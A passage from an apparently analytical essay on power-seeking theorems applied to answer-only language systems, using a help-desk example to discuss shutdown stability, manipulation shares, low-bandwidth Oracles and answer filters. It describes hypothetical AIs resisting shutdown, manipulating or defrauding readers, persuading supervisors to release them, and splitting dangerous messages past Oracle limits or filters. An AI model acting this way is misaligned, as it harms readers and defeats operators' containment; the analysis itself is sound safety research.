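| 0 | at least 0.94 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | | 64 | 56 |

"Bye" is the better reply in 64 of the 120 cases because a guaranteed outcome that is nearly the best is worth more than a gamble on the best one. With other reward values, such as 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, "more" is better for four times as many reward functions in the orbit as "bye". So neither reply is optimal for most reward functions, in the theorems' sense of "most".

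Chance prevents a copy only when the probabilities on the two sides differ. If closing is also a coin flip, because patient customers leave satisfied and hasty ones leave annoyed, then swapping its two outcomes with the two results of either answer gives a copy. The two answers provide two such copies, so by Turner and Tadepalli's bound at least two thirds of every orbit favors "more", counting ties as favoring it. But if 51% of customers left satisfied while the answers still split evenly, there would again be no copy.

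Even when a copy exists, an extra option may not make the choice that offers it more likely. In an example from Tarsney, one choice leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other choice lets the agent pick between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first lottery is a copy of the original with A and B exchanged, and the second is extra. But an agent that prefers A to B always makes the first choice, and an agent that prefers B to A always makes the second, so the two choices are equally likely.

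This example also seems to contradict the second part of Theorem 6.13, according to which the reverse claim is false if an extra option is uniquely best for some reward function. Here the extra lottery is uniquely best whenever the agent prefers the second outcome, but every orbit still splits evenly. That part therefore appears to need a further condition when outcomes depend on chance, though the theorem's main claim is unaffected.

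### What the answerer cannot see

In the coin-flip example, each customer reacts in a fixed way, and the uncertainty comes only from the answerer's ignorance. An answerer sees only text, so anything it can't observe about the reader has the same effect as chance.

One standard way to model such an agent is to replace the unknown state with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) explain in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that every partially observable MDP has a corresponding MDP whose states are these beliefs. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but a modeller can round them to a finite set.

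Using belief states gives the theorems a state that the agent can observe, but it doesn't make the environment symmetric. It also changes which goals the theorems count. Shuffling rewards among belief states produces goals about the answerer's own confidence, such as being 90% sure that the customer is patient, whatever the customer is really like. Few developers would choose such goals, or goals about unread text.

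A belief state also assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and is unsure only of its current position. An answerer may not know how readers react. Gunter and colleagues suggest combining all the environments the agent considers possible into one large model, so that doubt about the environment becomes doubt about the agent's position. They acknowledge that the number of states can grow dramatically. For the help desk, the combined model would contain a separate copy of the original model for every share of hasty customers that the answerer considers possible.

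Ignorance can even reverse which of two states gives an agent more power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomically large number of actions. In the first state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the second, one action leads to one end state, one to another, and all the rest to a third. With uniform rewards and full knowledge, the agent's POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can achieve only 1/2 on average from the second state, and the first state is better for it. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that depends on which policies the agent knows. For an answerer, a rare action might be the exact wording that would persuade a particular reader.

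An answerer can learn more by asking questions. Suppose asking about the router's lights also reveals whether the customer is patient. The answerer can then choose the better advice for each kind of customer. With uniform rewards, the probability that "more" is optimal returns to 2/3.

With any five different reward values, "more" now wins in at least 64 of the 120 cases in the orbit. It wins all 48 in which c has one of the two lowest rewards. When c has the third-highest reward, "more" wins at least the 16 cases in which the two highest rewards belong to different kinds of customer, because the answerer can then get a high reward from either kind. The theorems still don't apply, because the futures after "more" contain no copy of the certain outcome c, but the tendency they describe is present in each of these orbits.

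Tarsney argues that free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. An answerer that cares only about outcomes therefore never loses by learning about its readers, provided that the information is free and asking for it doesn't change how they react. This favours keeping the conversation open long enough to ask, which is a weaker conclusion than a tendency to control readers.

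### Outcomes with more than one route

Readers can also reach the same outcome without the answerer's help. A customer may restart the router after closing the session, or a technician may do it. Theorem 6.13 requires the two sets of futures it compares to share no outcomes with the agent's other options. This causes no difficulty when every option leads to one certain outcome, since two certain outcomes are either identical or separate. The requirement fails when one option leads to an outcome with certainty and another may lead there by chance.

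Suppose the answerer has three first replies. "Bye" always leads to the closed session, and instructions always lead to a restarted router. A referral leads to a technician, who is equally likely to restart the router or replace it. Without the referral, "bye" and the instructions would each be optimal with probability 1/2 under uniform rewards. With it, the probabilities are 5/12 for "bye", 4/12 for the instructions and 3/12 for the referral, the same as in the earlier case of an agent that could alternate between two states. The referral lowers the probability for the instructions more than for "bye" because the referral and the instructions are both more likely to be optimal when a restarted router has a high reward.

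A shared outcome can also strengthen the tendency to keep a session open. In the original example, with its three reliable repairs, if half of the customers who receive "bye" restart the router themselves, "bye" leads to c or w1 with equal probability. "Bye" can then be optimal only if c has the highest reward and the average reward of c and w1 is higher than the rewards of both w2 and w3. With uniform rewards, this happens with probability 7/48, or about 0.15, compared with 1/4 when no customers restart the router themselves. No copy exists, but "more" is still optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit.

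Many readers do what they were going to do anyway. Suppose that after "more", the customer follows the answerer's advice with probability p and otherwise asks a friend for help, whatever the advice was. If F is the reward when the customer asks a friend, and M is the highest reward among the three repairs, then "more" is better than "bye" when

R(c) < (1 − p)F + pM

This is the earlier condition for a discounting answerer, with p in place of the discount rate γ and F in place of the reward for the open session. With uniform rewards, "more" is optimal with probability 1/2 + p/4. This probability is 0.75 if customers always follow the advice and 0.55 if they follow it one time in five. As with discounting, some orbits favour "bye" at every p strictly between 0 and 1. So in this model, readers who often ignore advice weaken the tendency to favour "more", as a short planning horizon does.

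### Nearly symmetric environments

Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets of long-run outcomes to later work, but Turner suggested in a discussion with Ofer that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He reasoned that, under uniform rewards, a small change in the available futures should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. A strong tendency should therefore remain strong, and most reward functions in most orbits should still agree with it. Tarsney likewise notes that the probability that a random agent chooses one position over another varies continuously with the lotteries available from each.

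The coin-flip example can test this idea. Suppose each answer has a main outcome and a side outcome, and the answerer can't tell which will follow.

| Chance that an answer has its main outcome | Probability that "more" is optimal with uniform rewards |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.667 |
| 99% | 0.665 |
| 90% | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.617 |

Under uniform rewards, the tendency changes very little. But continuity doesn't preserve the claim about every orbit. When answers have their main outcome 99% of the time, the reward values 1, 0.99999, 0.995, 0.01 and 0 still make "bye" optimal in 64 of 120 cases. Similar values exist for any reliability below 100%, but they are unusual because the highest rewards must be very close together. For any fixed set of five different values, "more" is optimal in two thirds of the orbit once the answers are reliable enough. So if readers are almost perfectly predictable,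 the theorems' conclusion should hold in nearly all, but not all, orbits of randomly drawn reward functions.

Continuity is less useful when readers are far from predictable, because the symmetric case is then too different to serve as a guide. The probabilities have to be worked out for the particular readers and answers involved.

### Whether an agent that shuts down will keep doing so

Gunter and colleagues also study slight changes to an environment, but they ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown before the change will still shut down after it. Their results therefore don't show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown in nearly symmetric environments. The results concern a known reward function or a known policy, so they are more relevant to testing a particular answerer. They model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave.

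Their first theorem covers policies that are close to optimal. Under its measure, two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar states with similar probabilities. If every policy within ε of the optimal value in one environment reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, then every policy within ε/2 of the optimal value in any sufficiently similar environment does so in at most N + 1 steps on average. For example, if every answerer within ε of optimal closed the session in at most ten steps on average with the customers in testing, every answerer within ε/2 would close it in at most eleven on average with slightly different customers.

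The theorem requires the safe states in the new environment to be clearly different from all other states. Gunter and colleagues show why with an example they call "playing dead". They add a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that the agent has a small chance of leaving it at each step. They then redirect every path to shutdown into this state. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the old one, but near-optimal policies in it never reach the real safe state.

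Human readers easily create such states. A customer who stops typing may have closed the session for good or gone to look at the router, and the answerer receives the same silence either way. If a silent session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resuming at each step, it will stay silent for about 1,000 steps on average before the answerer can influence the customer again. For an average-optimal answerer, the two cases differ greatly however small that chance is, because a finite delay does not change its long-run average reward.

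The second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and needs no reward function. Each state contains the model's internal representation of the text, together with facts about the world that the model can't see, which could include a reader's intentions. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the environment can't cause a sudden drop in the probability that the model eventually shuts down. The drop is smaller than the size of the change multiplied by

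(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and it is closer to 1 the more slowly the model reaches shutdown. If each step ended the session with probability 1/10, λ would be 0.9, and with one safe state the factor would be 110. But a step in this model is a single token, so a probability of 1/1,000 is more realistic for an answerer that writes long replies. The factor is then about one million, and the bound does not rule out that even a change of one part in a million could reduce the probability of shutdown to zero.

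Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful in practice. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because a model that can distinguish testing from real use will represent the two differently, which makes the change between them larger. Both theorems count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists at first. An answerer could therefore talk a customer out of closing the session several times before letting it end and still meet the definition.

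## How the number of possible answers matters

If the environment is modeled as symmetric enough, the strength of the power-seeking tendency depends on how many different outcomes each option leaves within reach. In a model with world states, this means counting outcomes rather than the enormous number of strings that an answer-only system can choose from.

### Strings and outcomes

Suppose a language model writes answers of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. It can write 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different answers. If the help-desk customer responds to each one by restarting the router, changing the cable or closing the session, all these answers lead to only three outcomes. Each outcome has one reward, however many answers lead to it, so a random goal is equally likely to favour any of the three.

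Almost all 20-token strings are gibberish, and gibberish presumably makes the customer close the session. A system that chose tokens at random would therefore nearly always cause the customer to close the session, while one that answered optimally for a random goal would do so only one time in three.

In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues made a similar point about rare actions. In a small grid world from a textbook, 10 out of 11 reward functions make it optimal for a farsighted agent to avoid one particular end state, if rewards are independent and identically distributed. If the agent will end up there unless it acts, the same 10 out of 11 reward functions make prevention optimal, however complicated the necessary action is. Likewise, if only one string in 10⁹⁴ kept the customer online, an optimal answerer whose goal required the customer to stay would write that string,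 but a trained answerer would almost certainly never find it.

Different wordings of the same message can also lead to different outcomes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may choose a wording that makes its prediction come true. For example, "a 60% chance that the connection stays down" and "a 40% chance that it comes back" mean the same thing, but a customer who reads the first may be more likely to give up.

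### Keeping d outcomes within reach

In the closing-reader example, "more" can lead to three outcomes, but the calculation works for any number d. Suppose "bye" still leads to the closed session, and the open session lets the answerer choose among d other end states. If rewards are independent and uniform, each of the d + 1 end states is equally likely to be best for an average-optimal answerer, so "more" is optimal with probability d/(d + 1).

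| Outcomes behind "more" (d) | Probability that "more" is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

Turner and Tadepalli proved a bound that gives the same share of every orbit, counting ties as agreement. Most of the increase in this share comes from the first few outcomes. Going from 1,000 outcomes to a million adds less than 0.001 to the share, so the exact number hardly matters once an answerer can reach a few hundred outcomes.

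With discounting, even an unlimited number of outcomes doesn't make "more" certain to be optimal. The probability becomes (1 − γ)/2 + γd/(d + 1), which never exceeds (1 + γ)/2. At γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.75. The same limit applies to an average-optimal answerer if its readers follow its advice only half the time and otherwise do something it can't influence.

Beal and Smith found a related effect in chess. Among programs that score positions at random, those that searched further ahead consistently beat those that searched less far. The highest random score is more likely to follow a move that leads to many positions, so a deeper search favours moves that keep many further moves available. Having many available moves tends to be an advantage in chess.

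The value of d also depends on how finely the model divides outcomes. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner notes that the results stay the same if extra detail doubles the number of options on both sides. For example, if the answerer could also choose whether each of the four outcomes happened in the morning or the afternoon, six of the eight end states would lie behind "more", still three quarters. But a commenter pointed out that uneven detail changes the ratio. If the model recorded the minute of a restart, and the answerer could choose among ten minutes, there would be twelve end states behind "more" and one behind "bye". The probability would rise from 0.75 to 0.92 even though the router and the customer had not changed. Turner agreed, and called the result only the start of a theory about which details matter.

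### The share that manipulation can reach

A system that answers only once has no use for further options, so every answer leaves it with the same POWER. But it still chooses what happens next, and we can count outcomes to find which kinds of answer are likely to be optimal.

Suppose an AI can bring about any one of d outcomes with certainty by giving a single answer, and every outcome arrives after the same delay. If the outcomes' rewards are independent and uniform, each outcome is best with probability 1/d, so a class of answers that can reach p of the outcomes contains an optimal answer with probability p/d. This probability is the same whether the class has ten strings or 10⁹⁰. It also holds within every orbit of a reward function that gives the d outcomes different values.

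Suppose the class consists of manipulative answers, which work by deceiving or pressuring the reader. If these answers reach 5 of 100 outcomes, they include an optimal answer for 5% of goals. Manipulation can be optimal for most goals only if it reaches most of the distinct outcomes. This is close to Tarsney's point about near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has p/d close to 1.

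Manipulative answers can be optimal for a large share of goals without most goals requiring manipulation, because honest answers may reach some of the same outcomes. Suppose that honest answers can reach 60 of the 100 outcomes, manipulative answers can reach 70, and both can reach 30. A manipulative answer is then optimal for 70% of goals, but only 40% of goals have a best outcome that honest answers can't reach.

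Nobody has measured these shares for real readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played an Oracle and tried to persuade another person, who played its supervisor, to release it. The Oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. This is evidence that text can bring about one drastic outcome, but it doesn't show what fraction of all outcomes depends on manipulation.

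A measurement would also require deciding which outcomes to count separately. Suppose a single help-desk answer can lead to one of three repairs or trick the customer into giving up a bank password. If the theft counts as one outcome, manipulation is optimal with probability 1/4. If the answerer can control how much money is stolen, and each whole-dollar amount up to $2,000 counts separately, the probability is 2,000/2,003, or more than 99.8%. If the state includes the text of the answer, every string has its own outcome, so nearly all goals favour gibberish. The p/d result is therefore a poor basis for alarm or reassurance until someone can justify a way of dividing outcomes.

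### Choosing from a short list

Operators can limit the outcomes an AI can cause by limiting the answers it can give. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a low-bandwidth Oracle. It must choose from a list of answers, and its operators have made sure that none of them would lead to its release. In the most extreme version, it can answer only "yes" or "no". Operators who want more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

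If each answer has one certain effect, a list of 32 answers, or 5 bits, can reach at most 32 outcomes. People can also read all 32 answers and remove any that look dangerous. The 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings are too many to read. If one in a million of them is dangerous, there are 10⁸⁸ dangerous strings. An optimal answerer needs only one of these, and a filter that caught 99.9999% of them would still let 10⁸² through.

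Whether an answer is dangerous depends on the question and the reader. If an engineer asks whether to cut power to the whole network and will do whatever the Oracle recommends, "yes" is enough to cause serious harm.

Unlike a counterfactual Oracle, a low-bandwidth Oracle can earn its reward even when people read its answer, so people can judge its success themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an Oracle that picks the most promising project from a list of research proposals. Its operators fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, an assessment that can be entirely subjective.

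Limiting the Oracle to a list of answers makes it less useful, because it can't suggest anything its operators left off. A help-desk answerer limited to three repairs can't ask for a password, but it also can't tell a customer about a fourth kind of fault or explain how to carry out a repair. This loss of usefulness follows the same formula as the tendency to keep options open. With independent uniform rewards, the best of d outcomes has an average reward of d/(d + 1), so cutting the number of outcomes from 1,000 to three lowers that average from 0.999 to 0.75.

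A short list also allows self-fulfilling answers. In another of their examples, the Oracle names the company whose stock will perform best over the next week. Its reward falls evenly from 1 if that company comes first to 0 if it comes last. Investors who read the answer may buy the stock and raise its price, so the Oracle earns the most reward by naming a company that its own answer will push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the Oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

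### Many short answers

Asking many questions can undo the limit. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences, and they can lead to as many outcomes if each sequence leads the reader to a different one. For example, a customer with about a million possible settings to change could find one of them by halving the list with each question. The number of outcomes depends on how the reader uses the answers. A reader who only counted the "yes" answers could reach just 21 outcomes.

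The tendency to keep a session open also returns. Suppose that answering "no" to the first question makes the customer leave, while "yes" leads to 19 more yes-or-no questions. If every sequence of later answers has its own outcome, "yes" can lead to 524,288 outcomes and "no" to only one. An average-optimal answerer with random rewards would almost always say "yes", even though it can write only one word at a time.

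For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the Oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Using a new Oracle for each question doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In their example, operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each Oracle may supply half of a dangerous message because both would gain from the result. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but that doesn't make all 1,024 combinations safe.

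Dividing the question is safe if the operators can check the first answer, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before asking the second. A technician looking for one of 1,024 faults could first ask which of 32 groups contains the fault, test that group, and then ask which fault it is. Many questions can't be divided this way. For instance, the first half of a password usually can't be tested on its own.

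Over a long series of questions, safety therefore depends mainly on the Oracle's short planning horizon. The list limits what a single answer can do, but the reader remembers earlier answers even if the Oracle gives no weight to later ones. A shortsighted Oracle could still produce a dangerous sequence by accident. If one sequence in 1,048,576 were dangerous and the answers were effectively random, a service that held a million such conversations would produce about one dangerous sequence on average.

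### When one dangerous answer is enough

Ofer's sales chatbot suggests an objection to counting outcomes. An agent with a particular goal needs only one answer that serves it best, whatever share of the outcomes that answer represents. Suppose a help-desk answerer can reach 1,000 outcomes. In 999 of them the customer pays at most $40, and in the last a fraud brings in $2,000. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly at random, the fraud has a 1/1,000 chance of being best. But it is certain to be best for an answerer that maximizes payments, even with another million harmless outcomes.

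The two results differ because the goals people give a system don't assign unrelated rewards to different outcomes. The fraud is optimal for every goal that always assigns more reward to a larger payment. If 10% of answerers had such a goal and the rest had random rewards, the fraud would be optimal for 10.09% of answerers, nearly all of them in the first group. Predicting the behaviour of a particular answerer therefore depends much more on which goals are common than on the value of p/d.

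The objection applies equally to harmless answers, which can also be best for some goal. But it does affect what a restriction must achieve. If an answerer's goal favours fraud, removing half of its possible answers won't prevent the fraud unless that half contains every answer that leads to it.

### Recent restrictions on answers

Work from 2025 and 2026 restricts how much choice the system has over its answers, as well as their form. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that receives a question and a possible answer, and returns only the probability that the answer is correct. The system carries no state from one query to the next. According to the paper, this form greatly limits the system's freedom to choose its output.

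The system's remaining freedom depends partly on how precisely it states the probability. A probability in whole percentages has 101 possible values, fewer than seven yes-or-no answers could express. One with six decimal places has 1,000,001, nearly as many as 20 yes-or-no answers could express. A system that selected numbers for their effects on readers could use the extra digits, so numerical answers aren't necessarily low-bandwidth.

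Heitzig proposes a rule that leaves the system no choice of answer. The system starts from the probability of the event if it declines to answer. It then works out what the probability would be if readers saw that number as a forecast, uses the result as the next forecast, and repeats the process until the forecast is self-fulfilling. Under a mild assumption about how readers react, the system reports the whole interval between the starting point and the end point. For example, the founder's start-up has self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with 0.8 unstable. If the probability without an answer is 0.3, successive forecasts fall towards 0.1, so the system reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. Even if it would prefer the start-up to succeed, it can't choose 0.9.

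This removes the choice only if the system honestly estimates how readers would react, because false estimates would produce a different interval. Developers also can't easily train the system to be honest by scoring its intervals, since, as Heitzig notes, scoring rules that reward accurate sets of probabilities are hard to design.

Bengio and colleagues also let the system decline to answer. A safety filter estimates the odds of harm with and without releasing a prediction, and withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold. For example, if releasing a prediction raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3.

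The filter relies on the same predictor, so a dangerous predictor could underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many queries. If a harmful plan needed one particular wrong answer to each of 20 yes-or-no questions, only one in 1,048,576 patterns of answers would be dangerous. An agent that plans over all 20 answers could choose among that many outcomes, and it would find the one it wanted. Training that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers does not push it toward the dangerous pattern in this way. The argument covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, not those that a single wrong answer could cause.
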